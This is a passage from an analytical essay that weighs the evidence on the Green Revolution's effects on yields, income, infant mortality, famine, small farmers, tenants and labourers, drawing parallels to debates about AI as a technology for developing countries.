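| Philippines, 1975–77 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

In the early 1960s fertiliser was far cheaper relative to rice in India and the Philippines than it had been in Japan sixty years earlier, yet Indian and Filipino farmers harvested less than half as much rice per hectare as Japanese farmers had. Over the next twelve years yields rose by about a quarter in India, where the relative price of fertiliser hardly changed, and by more than a third in the Philippines, where it went up. Hayami and Ruttan concluded that farmers had lacked a rice variety that could use the fertiliser. The figures fit this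 explanation but don't prove it, because better irrigation also raises yields.

Asian farms were too small to earn back the cost of breeding such a variety, so public agencies or foundations had to pay for it. In *Induced Technical and Institutional Change* (1993), Hayami and Ruttan later said they were surprised that some reviewers thought they wanted to leave research mainly to the market.

The theory covers rules as well as inventions. A more productive seed makes it worth fixing whatever stops farmers from using it, such as insecure tenancies, poor credit or badly run canals, so the gains create pressure for reform. Hayami and Ruttan conceded that this can go wrong in very unequal societies. Owners of large estates often get subsidised loans and find it costly to supervise many labourers, so they want machines even where labour is cheap. If researchers serve these owners, their inventions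 will strengthen large farms further. This is close to what Griffin meant by landlord-biased research.

Other scholars thought the theory left out politics. Larry Burmeister argued that the South Korean government had pushed a rice variety called Tongil into areas that did not suit it, without adequate testing, so the state and not the market had directed the innovation. Hayami and Ruttan replied that an authoritarian government had only sped up the spread of an appropriate technology, which they called "ultra" induced innovation. If a government order counts as induced innovation just as a price does, it is hard to imagine evidence against the theory. Hayami and Ruttan were franker about other weaknesses, calling their tests of how institutions change "plausibility tests" and admitting that they had very little to say about societies where such progress was not happening, which is where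 people most need to know how better rules come about.

### Who led the original effort

Acemoglu reasons similarly about AI, which he called an "inappropriate technology" in a 2020 article for Project Syndicate. Economists used the term in the 1970s and 1980s for inventions that suit rich countries, where capital is plentiful, but not poor countries, where labour is plentiful. Researchers respond to scarcity in the countries where they work, but other countries may use the results. Ruttan noticed something similar at IRRI, whose scientists seemed to bring assumptions about land and labour from home.

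Acemoglu wants rich countries to steer AI towards helping workers, and suggests uses such as education, health care and advice for farmers. He also wants developing countries to set out their own vision for AI, with money and coordination from bodies such as the UN. He cites the Green Revolution as a precedent, which he says developing countries mostly led.

Some evidence supports him. The Breakthrough Institute argues that India's Green Revolution was developed mainly by and for Indians, and that the country's leaders adopted the technology to break free of Western powers. Hayami and Ruttan list the Indian Council of Agricultural Research and the University of the Philippines alongside IRRI among the organisations breeding rice to respond to fertiliser. Several other varieties reached farmers around the same time as IR8.

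But American money funded IRRI and Borlaug's wheat programme, as Acemoglu acknowledges, so his claim is stronger for adoption than for invention. Asian governments chose to import the seeds, subsidise fertiliser and breed local versions, although lenders such as USAID had some influence. The foreign-funded rice research was also fairly inexpensive, because breeders could build on similar types that Japan, the United States and other temperate countries already had.

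The Green Revolution was a partnership in which rich funders paid for the research and then gave away the product. An AI equivalent would need someone to pay for powerful models and let others adapt and share them. American officials supported rice research partly because they feared revolution. Acemoglu hopes that a shift in public opinion would force AI developers to listen, which seems a weaker motive.

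### AI as a public good

The Asian Development Bank commissioned a more detailed proposal, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which the United Nations University published. It examines what would qualify an AI system as a digital public good. The term covers open software, data, content and AI systems that respect privacy and the law, do no harm by design and help to meet the UN's development goals. A UN-backed alliance certifies them. It updated its standard for AI in 2025, but the university's rector writes in the foreword that no AI system has received formal recognition.

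Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, but Stinckwich and colleagues argue that users also need computing power, skilled staff, data in their own languages and a way to test whether the model works locally. Without this support, an open model can still leave them dependent on others. Free IR8 rice seed had the same limitation for farmers who lacked water and fertiliser.

Their ten recommendations include access to computing power for public-interest projects, public support for local-language data, local auditing, and ways for people to seek redress when a system harms them. They also want funders to check results before renewing support. The proposals are sensible, but they rest on existing literature, interviews and a survey with 37 participants. That evidence can show what specialists want, but not whether the proposals would work.

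Rethink Priorities is less hopeful in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026). It thinks AI will help most with problems such as tropical disease and poor weather forecasts, which may not be the main reasons countries stay poor. A government that already works well could use AI to collect taxes or detect fraud. Where a small elite runs the country for its own benefit, AI could make surveillance cheaper and reform less likely.

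The group's argument about labour also undercuts Hayami and Ruttan's hope that new technology creates pressure for better institutions. They believed that high-yield seeds usually increased the demand for workers. Rulers who need a productive workforce have a reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI replaces workers, that reason weakens, and the technology that raises output could also make good institutions harder to build.

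The institutional position has a serious problem. If technology helps only where institutions are already good, the countries that most need help are the least likely to get it, and its forecast for them is much the same as the critics'. The position also makes it too easy to blame every harm on bad rules afterwards. The Moroccan project had a good written rule that nobody enforced. To test the position, we need cases where people used the same technology under different rules and got different results.

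### The questions that divide the three positions

The three sides overlap more than the arguments between them suggest. Griffin wanted different research, and Hayami and Ruttan note that even the harshest critics seldom proposed withholding the seeds. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

- How much grain did the new seeds add to what farmers would have grown anyway? The optimists need a large number. A small one would reduce the benefits, but also the harm that anyone can blame on the seeds.
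- Did poor farmers and labourers end up worse off, or did they gain less than landowners? Frankel's argument survives if they only gained less. The claim that the poor became poorer does not.
- Did higher yields allow farmers to use less land, or did they make farming profitable enough to expand? How far did wheat and rice replace pulses and oilseeds?
- Would groundwater have fallen as far if governments had charged farmers the full cost of water and power? If not, the institutional position gains support, unless the farmers who profited from the seeds were also the ones who won the subsidies.
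- Could farmers and governments still change course once they relied on the new seeds and fertiliser?
- Does AI produce more discoveries or mainly more papers? Who can use the systems that make the discoveries, and how much energy, water and other resources do the systems and their inventions use up?

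## How much did high-yield crops add to what would have happened anyway?

Between 1960 and 2000, India's wheat yield rose from 0.86 to 2.79 tonnes per hectare, and infant deaths fell from 164 to 67 per thousand births (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India*, 2020). The new seeds may not account for all of either change, because over the same forty years Indian farmers also got more irrigation and fertiliser, health workers vaccinated children, and more mothers learned to read. Without the seeds, farmers might have ploughed more land or improved their local varieties, and the government might have bought more grain abroad.

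Comparing countries that adopted HYVs early with those that adopted them late does not show how much the crops added. A government that is good at getting seed and fertiliser to farmers is probably good at other things too, so its people might have grown richer anyway. Gollin and colleagues therefore compared crops within the same country before comparing countries.

### Crops with new seeds and crops without

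The study combines crop yields for 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010 with the dates when an international research centre first released a high-yielding variety (HYV) of each of 16 crops. Nine minor crops, including quinoa, buckwheat and taro, never attracted much breeding effort, so they show how yields changed without HYVs.

The order of release had little to do with any one country's prospects. Breeders of wheat, rice and maize could build on decades of work in rich countries, while breeders of cassava or sorghum had far less to build on. This makes the study a *natural experiment*, meaning it uses differences in exposure that the people affected did not choose. The table gives release years for some of the main crops and Gollin and colleagues' estimates of how much faster each crop's yield grew afterwards, relative to crops without HYVs.

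| Crop | First HYV released | Extra yield growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1965 | 1.39 |
| Rice | 1966 | 1.15 |
| Maize | 1966 | 1.41 |
| Barley | 1979 | 0.98 |
| Millet | 1982 | 0.24 (too small to distinguish from zero) |
| Sorghum | 1983 | 0.65 |
| Cassava | 1984 | 0.68 |

The comparison is between crops in the same country and year, so a drought or cheap fertiliser that affected all crops equally would not change the result. Before the first high-yielding variety of a crop appeared, the crop's yield followed the same trend as the yields of other crops. Afterwards it rose relative to them, by an average of 9 per cent after ten years and 75 per cent after forty.

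It took time for farmers to start using the seeds and for breeders to adapt them to local conditions. Evenson and Gollin's *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (2001) reports that the first short rice varieties would have suited only about 35 per cent of India's rice land. Later varieties that resisted local pests and diseases suited more than 80 per cent. This delay matters to anyone who cites the Green Revolution as a precedent for fast benefits. Although the seeds were freely available and the need was urgent, they had added less than a tenth to the average crop after ten years, the upper end of Amodei's timetable for AI.

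### Working out a country's exposure

Countries gained different amounts because they already grew different crops. Gollin and colleagues took each crop's share of the value of a country's food harvest in 1961–64, multiplied it by the gain that crop had made since its high-yield varieties were released, and added up the results. They used the old shares because farmers later switched to crops with high-yield varieties, and a government that encouraged the switch may have helped the economy in other ways.

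Suppose that one country's food harvest was 80 per cent rice and 20 per cent cassava, and that its neighbour's was the reverse. By 2010 rice had enjoyed 44 years of extra growth at 1.15 per cent, which multiplies its yield by 1.659 if the growth compounds continuously. Cassava had enjoyed 26 years at 0.68 per cent, which multiplies its yield by 1.193. Average yields would then have risen as follows:

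- Rice country: 0.8 × 1.659 + 0.2 × 1.193 = 1.566, a gain of 57 per cent.
- Cassava country: 0.2 × 1.659 + 0.8 × 1.193 = 1.286, a gain of 29 per cent.

In 1980, before cassava growers had any high-yielding varieties, the gains would have been 14 per cent and about 3.5 per cent. For the average country in the study, the same calculation gives the 44 per cent rise in yields by 2010.

To estimate the effect on incomes, Gollin and colleagues gave more weight to places where more people farmed. If both imaginary countries had the same income in 1961 and 70 per cent of their workers were farmers, the main estimate implies that people in the rice country would have been about 46 per cent richer by 2010. That difference is much bigger than the extra food alone could produce. They explain it partly by people leaving farms for more productive work, and partly by smaller families, which left each worker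 with fewer children to support.

### What a delay would have cost

Gollin and colleagues used these estimates to compare the developing world of 2010 with three alternatives.

| Change by 2010 | Ten-year delay | 25-year delay | No Green Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food crop yields | −15% | −33% | −49% |
| Income per head | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| Income per head, least developed countries | −19% | −40% | −55% |
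| Population | +4% | +10% | +18% |

They trust the last column least because it assumes that nothing else would have filled the gap. Companies or national institutes would probably have bred similar crops eventually. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* (2025) reports that China's state-funded breeders produced most of the country's high-yielding varieties in the 1970s and 1980s, with some international help. It is therefore more sensible to assume a delay of at least ten years, which would have cost $1,273 per person in 2010 and $83 trillion in total since 1965, roughly a year of world output.

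In the least developed countries the loss would have been only $392 per person, but this is a slightly larger share of income because people there are much poorer. Gollin and colleagues applied the average effect to the crops each country grew, rather than measuring the effect separately in these countries. Most of the least developed countries are in Africa, where farmers took up few of the early varieties because breeders had developed them for Asia and Latin America. The $392 may therefore be too high.

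High-yield crops reduced deaths among infants and adults, but they reduced births by more, so the population grew more slowly. Had the crops arrived ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010. This contradicts an old fear that more food would only increase the population until everyone was as hungry as before. The usual explanation for the fall in births is that parents with higher incomes choose to have fewer children and spend more on each one's education.

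I would trust the yield estimates more than the income estimates.

When Gollin and colleagues leave rice out of the calculation, the effect of high-yield crops on income is no longer statistically significant. They argue that this only moves a real part of the Green Revolution into the comparison group, and that the effect returns once they include rice separately. That is reasonable, but much of the result then comes from rice-growing countries, many of them in parts of Asia that grew quickly for other reasons too. The effect survives controls for geography, trade and market reforms, but shrinks by about a fifth when they allow for how fast each country was growing before 1965. The economist Jacob Moscona used a similar design and found no gain in national income, because high-yield crops helped farming but shrank manufacturing.

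The estimates also leave out environmental damage, which is mostly not included in national income, and any effects that reached all countries at once. If cheaper rice on the world market helped people in countries that grew none, a comparison between countries would not capture that benefit.

### A simulated world without the new varieties

Evenson and Gollin tried to estimate these worldwide effects in a study they summarized in Science in 2003. They used an IFPRI model of farm markets that covers 18 commodities and 37 countries or groups of countries. They removed the gains that developing countries had made from plant breeding since 1965, kept those of rich countries, and let prices, planting and trade adjust until supply matched demand. Such adjustments produce what economists call *general-equilibrium effects*, which reach people through prices and wages even if they never used the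 technology.

In this simulated 1999, food crops cost 35 to 66 per cent more than they really did. The lower figure is for losing only the gains from breeding, and the higher one is for losing a quarter of other productivity gains as well. Evenson and Gollin note that prices rose less than many people expect. Farmers in rich countries limited the rise by growing and exporting more, though poor countries could afford only some of the extra grain. Farmers everywhere also used more land. The share of young children who were malnourished was 6 to 8 percentage points higher across the developing world, or 32 to 42 million more children, and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia.

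They also simulated a world in which national breeding programmes carried on without the international centres. The Green Revolution in that simulation was still about 60 per cent as large as the real one, which is evidence against crediting all of it to IRRI and Borlaug.

The simulation shows why a smaller harvest would not have meant an equally large fall in what people ate. It can't prove that the seeds raised yields, because Evenson and Gollin built those gains into the model. Its results also depend on how strongly they assumed farmers and buyers would respond to prices.

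### Infant deaths

Studies of infant mortality come closer to measuring whether people were better off. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) uses surveys in which mothers in 37 countries listed their children's births and deaths. The data cover about 600,000 children born in rural areas between 1961 and 2000 to mothers who had never moved.

Nobody recorded which seeds most of these villages planted, so the researchers estimated HYV use by combining maps of local crops with national figures on how quickly farmers adopted HYVs of each crop. Farmers in northern Nigeria, for example, mainly grew millet, and suitable HYVs arrived only in the 1980s, so they got the new seeds later than farmers in areas that grew other crops. The researchers then checked whether infant deaths fell faster than the national trend in places where HYVs spread faster.

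Von der Goltz and colleagues estimate that high-yield varieties (HYVs) reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Infant mortality fell from 18 to 8 per cent over the whole period, so HYVs would account for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. The estimate already includes any harm from the chemicals that farmers used with HYVs, because the same children were exposed to them. The result held when the researchers compared siblings, and when they replaced each country's adoption figures with those of its neighbours. Reassuringly, Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar effect using a different method, which compared Indian districts.

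The benefits were larger in poorer households, and about three times as large in South Asia as in Africa. Boys gained more than girls overall, although girls gained more in the estimates for South Asia. The benefit to girls was clear only in countries where their school enrollment was closer to that of boys, which suggests that some families gave the extra food or money to their sons first.

UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* translates the result into 3 to 6 million infant deaths averted each year by 2000. That many would require well over 100 million births a year, so the figure must extend the rural result to cities and to countries outside the sample, such as China. The true number could be much smaller and still be very large.

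### Did the seeds prevent a famine in India?

All of these estimates are more modest than the popular story that Borlaug's wheat saved India from starving. Baranski and Ollenburger say in *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the role of the new varieties in preventing famine is overstated. They note that India's food production had been rising steadily for more than 15 years before its farmers adopted the new wheat in 1967.

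The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone makes a related argument, drawing on a history by John Perkins. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an advocacy group, quotes his view that the Green Revolution mainly replaced cheap American wheat with Indian wheat. "I'm thinking that India wouldn't have starved even without the Green Revolution," he wrote. If he is right, India would have imported more American wheat if it hadn't grown Borlaug's. Evenson and Gollin's simulation partly supports this, since rich countries export more in it too. The disagreement is about how much India could have bought and how long the United States would have kept the price low.

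The econometric studies can't support the claim that high-yield crops prevented a famine, because they measure effects over decades. A 9 per cent gain after ten years would not have stopped a famine in 1967. High-yield wheat did spread through South Asia much faster than the average crop, covering nearly 10 million hectares by 1970, but that was still a few years after the danger was supposedly greatest. Seeds can save millions of lives without preventing a famine, if slightly better-fed mothers lose fewer babies every year.

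It is harder to say whether food production began to grow faster. Hayami and Ruttan's figures for rice, given earlier, imply that Indian yields grew by about 1.8 per cent a year between the mid-1950s and the mid-1960s, and by about 2 per cent a year over the following twelve years. The similar rates support the historians, although the figures are too rounded to rule out a real change. Indian wheat yields, by contrast, began to climb only in the late 1960s, according to Gollin and colleagues, so earlier growth in the wheat harvest must have come mostly from planting more land, which a country can't do forever. Even if total production grew at the same rate before and after 1967, that growth might have slowed without the new seeds.

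### Seeds, fertiliser and policy

Baranski and Ollenburger also stress how much the new wheat depended on fertiliser, irrigation and government advice to farmers. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of farming research, attributes 36 per cent of the yield gains in Latin America to improved varieties and 64 per cent to other inputs.

De Datta's trials of IR8 showed that the extra rice needed both the seed and the fertiliser, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. It makes more sense to ask how much farmers would have harvested with the same fertiliser and the old seeds. Gollin and colleagues cite field studies in which high-yielding varieties produced at least 50 per cent more than traditional varieties with the same inputs.

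The historians' point does expose a weakness in the comparison between crops. The comparison removes the effect of policies that helped all crops equally, but not of policies that favoured wheat and rice. If a government guaranteed a good price for wheat just as the new seed arrived, or moved the best land and water from lentils to wheat, the whole difference between the crops is counted as an effect of the seed. The estimates therefore measure the combined effect of the seed and the support. That is the right measure if governments offered the support because of the seed, but it overstates the seed's contribution if they would have offered it anyway.

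The two sides disagree more directly about hunger. Baranski and Ollenburger write that the Green Revolution did little to reduce food insecurity, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in infant deaths, especially in poor households. IATP objects, much as Griffin did, that hunger depends more on people's rights and incomes than on the size of the harvest. It cites the economist Amartya Sen, who used *entitlement* to mean a person's means of obtaining food, such as land, wages, trade or public support. It also cites a study by Smith and Haddad that attributes 54 per cent of the fall in child malnutrition between 1970 and 1995 to women's education and status. But both explanations can be true. Von der Goltz and colleagues still found an effect from the seeds after taking mothers' education into account.

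IATP is less fair to Evenson and Gollin. It summarises their evidence as an inability to imagine another way of growing the food. They did write in Science, as Mantell (2003) reported, that it was "unclear what alternative scenario" would have met people's needs with less environmental harm. But they had also simulated an alternative, whose assumptions critics can dispute.

Researchers could settle some of this with records of how much land each Indian district planted with HYVs from 1960 to 2000. They could compare districts with similar irrigation but different crops, and count all the food produced, including the pulses that wheat displaced. If total production grew no faster where the new wheat spread, the historians would be right about output. Records of how much fertiliser went to each crop would help to separate the effect of the seed from that of the policies that came with it. To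 answer the famine question, researchers would need evidence of how much more grain the United States would have sent to India in the late 1960s, and on what terms.

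## Did poor farmers and labourers lose?

The early critics expected that small farmers could not afford the new seeds and would lose their land to richer neighbours. They also expected landlords to evict tenants and machines to replace labourers. If all this had happened, a country could have grown much more rice while its poorest people lost the means to buy any.

In *Growth and Entitlements* (1993), the economist S. R. Osmani examined the predictions one at a time, mostly with evidence from South Asia. He thought the critics were right to ask about people's entitlement to food, in Sen's sense, and that the optimists had been too easily satisfied by a bigger harvest. By 1993 most researchers accepted that the critics' worst fears had not come true, and Osmani wanted to know why.

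### Small farmers and the cost of the seeds

Griffin pointed out that farmers who planted high-yielding varieties needed money before the harvest. Banks preferred to lend to large farmers. A large farmer could also survive a failed harvest, while a small farmer who had borrowed to pay for fertiliser might not.

Osmani reports that until about the mid-1970s, researchers almost always found that large and middling farmers were the main adopters. One of the places they studied was North Arcot, a rice-growing district in Tamil Nadu, southern India. *Green Revolution And After* (Harriss-White and Harriss, 2007) reports that Nanjamma Chinnappa's analysis of a 1970s survey there found that larger farmers had better access to cash, pumps and fertiliser. In her view, this contradicted the claim that the technology was scale-neutral.

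Almost all later studies found that small farmers had caught up, and in many cases they planted a larger share of their land with HYVs than large farmers did. Osmani's first explanation is that the risk had fallen. Small farmers had watched their neighbours bring in good harvests year after year. With reliable irrigation, HYV harvests also varied less than rain-fed harvests of traditional varieties. B. D. Dhawan found that output became steadier after the new seeds arrived in nine of the eleven Indian states with reliable data, though critics had objected that India's total output became less stable.

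Credit also became easier to get. In 1960/61 village credit societies in Punjab lent about as much per hectare as those in the rest of India, and by 1977/78 they lent twice as much. Large farmers took most of the official credit, but some of them lent it on. In Bangladesh more than two-thirds of the money from official lenders quickly passed into informal lending. In Punjab people told stories of large farmers who borrowed cheaply from a bank and lent to small farmers at a higher rate. Critics saw this as exploitation, but Osmani thinks it was useful because the banks would not have lent to the small farmers directly. Both views are partly right, since the small farmer got the fertiliser but the lender took part of the gain.

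Subsidies also did much to help small farmers adopt high-yielding varieties (HYVs). The government of Bangladesh paid more than half the cost of fertiliser in the early years and subsidised irrigation even more heavily. Surveys there found that small farmers used more fertiliser per acre than large farmers, despite receiving less credit. Small farmers also relied on family members, who need less supervision than hired workers, which helped because HYVs require a lot of careful work.

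Osmani thinks that without public irrigation, subsidies and credit, small farmers would very likely have stayed behind and the critics would have been right. This supports the view that who gains depends on institutions. But these policies were hardly designed for the poor, since large farmers received the same subsidies and governments did almost nothing about land reform.

Farmers who adopted the new varieties late also profited less than those who adopted them early. Lipton and Longhurst (1985), in *Modern Varieties, International Agricultural Research, and the Poor*, point out that the first adopters sold their larger harvests before other farmers' grain brought the price down.

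### Why rich farmers did not buy up the land

Osmani complains that critics often treated evidence of a widening gap between large and small farmers as evidence that small farmers were being ruined. The critics linked the two by arguing that large farmers would use their new wealth to buy their neighbours' land.

Osmani argues that when land becomes more profitable and attracts more buyers, less of it may be sold. In poor and crowded countryside, most people sell land only in an emergency, when they need a fixed sum and can't borrow it. Suppose a family needs 1,000 rupees to pay a doctor. If land costs 5,000 rupees a hectare, the family must sell a fifth of a hectare. If the new seeds double the price, it has to sell only a tenth. A family whose own harvest has improved will also have fewer emergencies.

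Shergill tested this in 14 villages in Punjab by checking the official records of land sales from 1952/53 to 1978/79 against interviews with the people involved. The amount of land sold grew by 7.9 per cent a year before 1966/67 and fell by 1.1 per cent a year afterwards, even though land prices rose faster in the later period. Population growth in Punjab slowed in that period too, which would have reduced sales anyway. In Bangladesh, a survey found that small farmers had sold about 2 per cent of their land in villages where the new technology had spread and 5 per cent in villages where it had not, although the two groups were about equally crowded.

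The argument holds only if the seller gets the higher price, but the small farmers in Griffin's Moroccan case did not get it. High-yield seeds gave buyers less chance to profit from inside knowledge, because everyone could see the crop in the field.

### Tenants

Wolf Ladejinsky, an American expert on land reform, wrote that landowners in the Indian state of Bihar in 1969 did not want to share the rights to improved land with their tenants, and that "their preference is to be rid of them."

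Osmani replies that a landlord can also profit from a better crop by taking a share of what his tenant grows. Eviction makes sense only if hired labourers would now earn the landlord more than a tenant would, and Osmani thinks the seeds usually favoured tenants instead. A tenant keeps part of the harvest, so he has a reason to work carefully that a labourer on a daily wage lacks. Farmers have to transplant HYV rice in lines, weed it thoroughly and fertilise it at the right time, so careless work costs the landlord more than it used to. That gives the landlord a stronger reason to keep a tenant and help him buy fertiliser. In West Bengal in the late 1970s, landlords who wanted their tenants to adopt the seeds shared the costs in nearly two-thirds of cases.

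Tenancy did decline in most of South Asia. But governments were also passing laws to protect tenants, and many landlords took their land back before the laws could stop them. In Punjab and Haryana, the Indian states with the most tractors, most of the evictions happened before the new seeds arrived. Later, some large farmers there began to rent land from small ones to make full use of their machines. In Bangladesh, where farmers had few machines, 35 per cent of HYV growers rented land in the main HYV season, compared with 16 per cent of farmers growing traditional rice.

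This is the weakest part of Osmani's case, and he admits that the evidence is scant. In the Bangladeshi figures, farmers who rented land were more likely to grow HYVs, but ambitious farmers may have been more likely to do both. He also accepts that tractors make hired labour easier to supervise, which could make it worthwhile for landlords to evict tenants. Even a tenant who kept his land could gain very little if the landlord raised the rent.

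### Machines and jobs

The seeds themselves created work. Replacing traditional varieties with high-yielding ones could increase the labour used on an acre in Bangladesh by 40 to 50 per cent. Hired labour increased even more, because most of the extra work came in the busiest weeks, when farm families were already fully occupied. Mechanical pumps created more jobs by allowing farmers to grow a crop in the dry season, while tractors and threshing machines reduced the work available.

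The political economist T. J. Byres argued that the seeds would make these machines necessary, because farmers would have to finish many tasks in a short time. If he was right, tractors should have increased yields or allowed farmers to grow more crops a year. Studies from many parts of Asia found almost no effect on yields, and in South Asia tractors barely changed the number of crops grown each year. Osmani concludes that farmers bought them largely because governments made them cheap through low tariffs, subsidies and easy loans.

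Tractors were widely used in Sri Lanka about a decade before the new rice varieties arrived. A Marxist agriculture minister promoted them in the 1950s as preparation for collective farming, and later policymakers hoped they would attract educated young people who did not want to "go behind a buffalo". By 1961/62 tractors were ploughing 36 per cent of the rice land in the main season.

Osmani blames policymakers who confused modernisation with machinery. Lipton and Longhurst are more suspicious, reporting that farm employers lobbied successfully for cheaper credit, fuel and tractor hire, and used machines to cover a labour shortage they had previously met by hiring migrants. If so, the seeds did contribute to job losses, because they had made labour scarce.

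Machines reduced labourers' gains. They may have lowered the total demand for hired workers in Sri Lanka, and by the 1980s larger harvests in Punjab and Haryana created very few extra jobs. But between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, farm labourers' real wages rose in several parts of India and did not fall anywhere, even though the number of workers was growing. That would be surprising if the new farming had destroyed more jobs than it created.

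### What happened in eleven villages

Much of this evidence compares places that also differed in other ways. *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (Hazell and Ramasamy, 1991) instead compares the same villages before and after most farmers adopted the seeds. A team from Cambridge and Madras universities surveyed 11 randomly chosen villages in North Arcot in 1973/74. They found HYVs on only about 13 per cent of the rice land, though the official figure was 39 per cent. Hazell and Ramasamy's team surveyed 345 households in the same villages in 1982/83, when HYVs covered more than 90 per cent. The average farm in the area had 1.2 hectares, and about a third of rural households were landless labourers. The district was far from any large city, so most of its growth came from farming.

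Because 1982/83 was a year of severe drought, the researchers went back the following year, but they could afford to revisit only the five villages with the least reliable water. The table gives average household incomes in those villages, adjusted for inflation.

| Type of household | 1973/74 (rupees) | 1983/84 (rupees) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice farms up to 1 hectare | 1,199 | 2,286 | +91% |
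| Rice farms over 1 hectare | 2,764 | 3,268 | +18% |
| Farms without rice | 1,732 | 2,032 | +17% |
| Landless labourers | 935 | 2,102 | +125% |
| Households outside farming | 1,187 | 1,837 | +55% |

Landless labourers started with the lowest incomes and gained the most. However, the figures exaggerate the improvement because 1973/74 was a dry year and 1983/84 a wet one. The samples were also tiny, with the 1973/74 averages for rice farms in these villages based on 15 small farms and five large ones. Most large farmers had already adopted HYVs by 1973/74, so the comparison leaves out their earlier increase in yields.

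Hazell and Ramasamy used a model of the regional economy to remove the effect of the weather. They estimated that the Green Revolution raised the incomes of both farmers and landless labourers by about 30 per cent, and those of households outside farming by about 20 per cent. The labourers' gain is much smaller than the table shows, but still large.

The reason the labourers gained is less clear. HYVs needed slightly more work per hectare than the improved local varieties that farmers in North Arcot had grown before, but pumps and threshing machines saved more labour than the HYVs added. The average rice farm used about 4 per cent less labour on its crops in 1983/84 than ten years earlier, and a quarter less casual hired labour. Yet real wages rose by about 20 per cent for men and half as much for women, because fewer people were looking for farm work. Members of large-farm households had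 mostly stopped working for wages, other people had left the area or found work outside farming, and a government programme had expanded milk production.

Harriss-White and Harriss, who worked on both surveys, conclude that wages rose more because of these changes outside rice farming, public employment schemes and subsidised credit than because of the seeds. Hazell and his colleagues would answer that a growing farm economy created some of the other jobs. They estimated that each extra rupee of farm income added 0.87 to 1.18 rupees to the rest of the local economy, as farmers spent their money and needed more milling, transport and repairs. Harriss-White and Harriss accept that this happened but think inequality weakened the effect, partly because money left the area instead of paying for local work. The accuracy of the 30 per cent figure for labourers' gains depends on how strong the effect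 was, because the model includes the indirect jobs.

*The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* (2020) records that researchers kept studying the area until 2014. But the last of the five rounds of research covered only one of the original 11 villages, so the later work can't show whether the gains lasted across the district.

### If everyone gained, why were so many people still poor?

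Lipton and Longhurst accepted that small farmers eventually adopted the seeds, that the seeds created jobs and that food became cheaper. But they noted that poverty had hardly changed in India and Bangladesh since the late 1960s and had worsened in Africa. If every group of poor people had gained, there should have been fewer poor people. They called this the "MV-poverty mystery", after "modern varieties", their name for HYVs.

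Part of their answer is that employers take back what labourers gain from cheaper food. The same wage buys more, so more people want to work, and employers can pay less and still find enough workers. In a 1989 book, Lipton and Longhurst added that if the seeds raise wages instead, labourers buy more food, which raises its price until they are no better off.

Osmani rejects both arguments. The first assumes that many poor people are choosing not to work until wages improve, but they can't afford to wait. Most people without work are already looking for it, so cheaper food would not bring in many new workers. The second leaves out the larger harvest, which pushes food prices down while higher wages push them up.

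Lipton and Longhurst also relied on a study by Gustav Papanek, which found that farm wages in India adjust fully to food prices within two years. Osmani points out that Papanek held farm output constant, so the study measured the effect of ordinary inflation. If all prices double, wages will probably double before long, but that doesn't mean wages will fall when a good harvest makes food cheaper than other things.

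Osmani's explanation is population growth. As families divide their land among more children, some farms become too small to live on. Their owners sell them and look for work, so the number of labourers grows faster than the population. Farmers in India and Bangladesh had also nearly run out of new land to plough by the time the seeds arrived, so ploughing new land could no longer provide jobs as it once had. The seeds therefore had to create a lot of work just to keep labourers from becoming poorer.

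He expresses this as a condition. Labourers gain only if

growth of output ÷ growth of population > *e*ₛ ÷ *e*_d,

where *e*ₛ is the percentage increase in the supply of labour for each 1 per cent increase in population, and *e*_d is the percentage increase in the demand for labour for each 1 per cent increase in output. Osmani argues that *e*ₛ is usually above one and *e*_d well below it. Suppose they are 1.25 and 0.5, and the population grows by 2 per cent a year. The supply of labour then grows by 2.5 per cent, so output must grow by more than 5 per cent a year before labourers gain. If it grows by 4 per cent, the country has more food per person every year, but labourers find it harder to get work.

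Osmani estimates that in Bangladesh, between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, high-yielding varieties increased the demand for hired labour by nearly 15 per cent while the number of labouring households grew by 60 per cent.

If he is right, labourers should have done well in Punjab, where output grew far faster than the population. But Pranab Bardhan had found that wages, employment and labouring households' income from wages were all lower there in 1974/75 than in 1964/65. Drought and inflation, however, made 1974/75 an unusually bad year. The average real wage in Punjab fell to 2.54 rupees a day, from an average of 3.39 over the previous five years. Wages were also only part of labourers' income. According to Sudipto Mundle's analysis of the same survey, their total income per head was about 50 per cent higher even in 1974/75 than a decade earlier.

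Osmani makes the stronger argument about wages, but his theory about population is hard to disprove because he can credit the seeds if poverty falls and blame population growth if it doesn't. Punjab is a useful test, but it is only one state. He also treats population growth as separate from the seeds, while Gollin and colleagues later found that high-yield crops slowed it. If so, the seeds eventually also helped labourers by limiting the number of people competing with them for work.

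Later figures resolve part of the mystery. IFPRI reports that the share of rural Indians below the poverty line fluctuated between 50 and 65 per cent before the mid-1960s, then fell steadily to about a third by 1993. Some of the earlier pessimism came from the choice of years. Griffin and Ghose, whose data ended in 1973/74, did not find the decline in poverty that Montek Ahluwalia found between 1967/68 and 1977/78.

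### Farmers who never got the seeds

The people with most reason to fear the new seeds were farmers who could not plant them. Suppose that HYVs raise yields by 40 per cent on the farms that use them, and that the extra grain lowers the price by 25 per cent. Three people who depend on grain would then fare very differently:

- A farmer who plants HYVs sells 1.40 times as much grain at 0.75 times the old price. His revenue rises by 5 per cent, before he pays for extra fertiliser and water.
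- A farmer who can't plant them sells the same amount at the lower price, so his revenue falls by 25 per cent.
- A labourer who spends 60 per cent of his income on grain can buy everything he bought before for 85 per cent of what it used to cost (0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40). If his wage stays the same, he is about 18 per cent better off.

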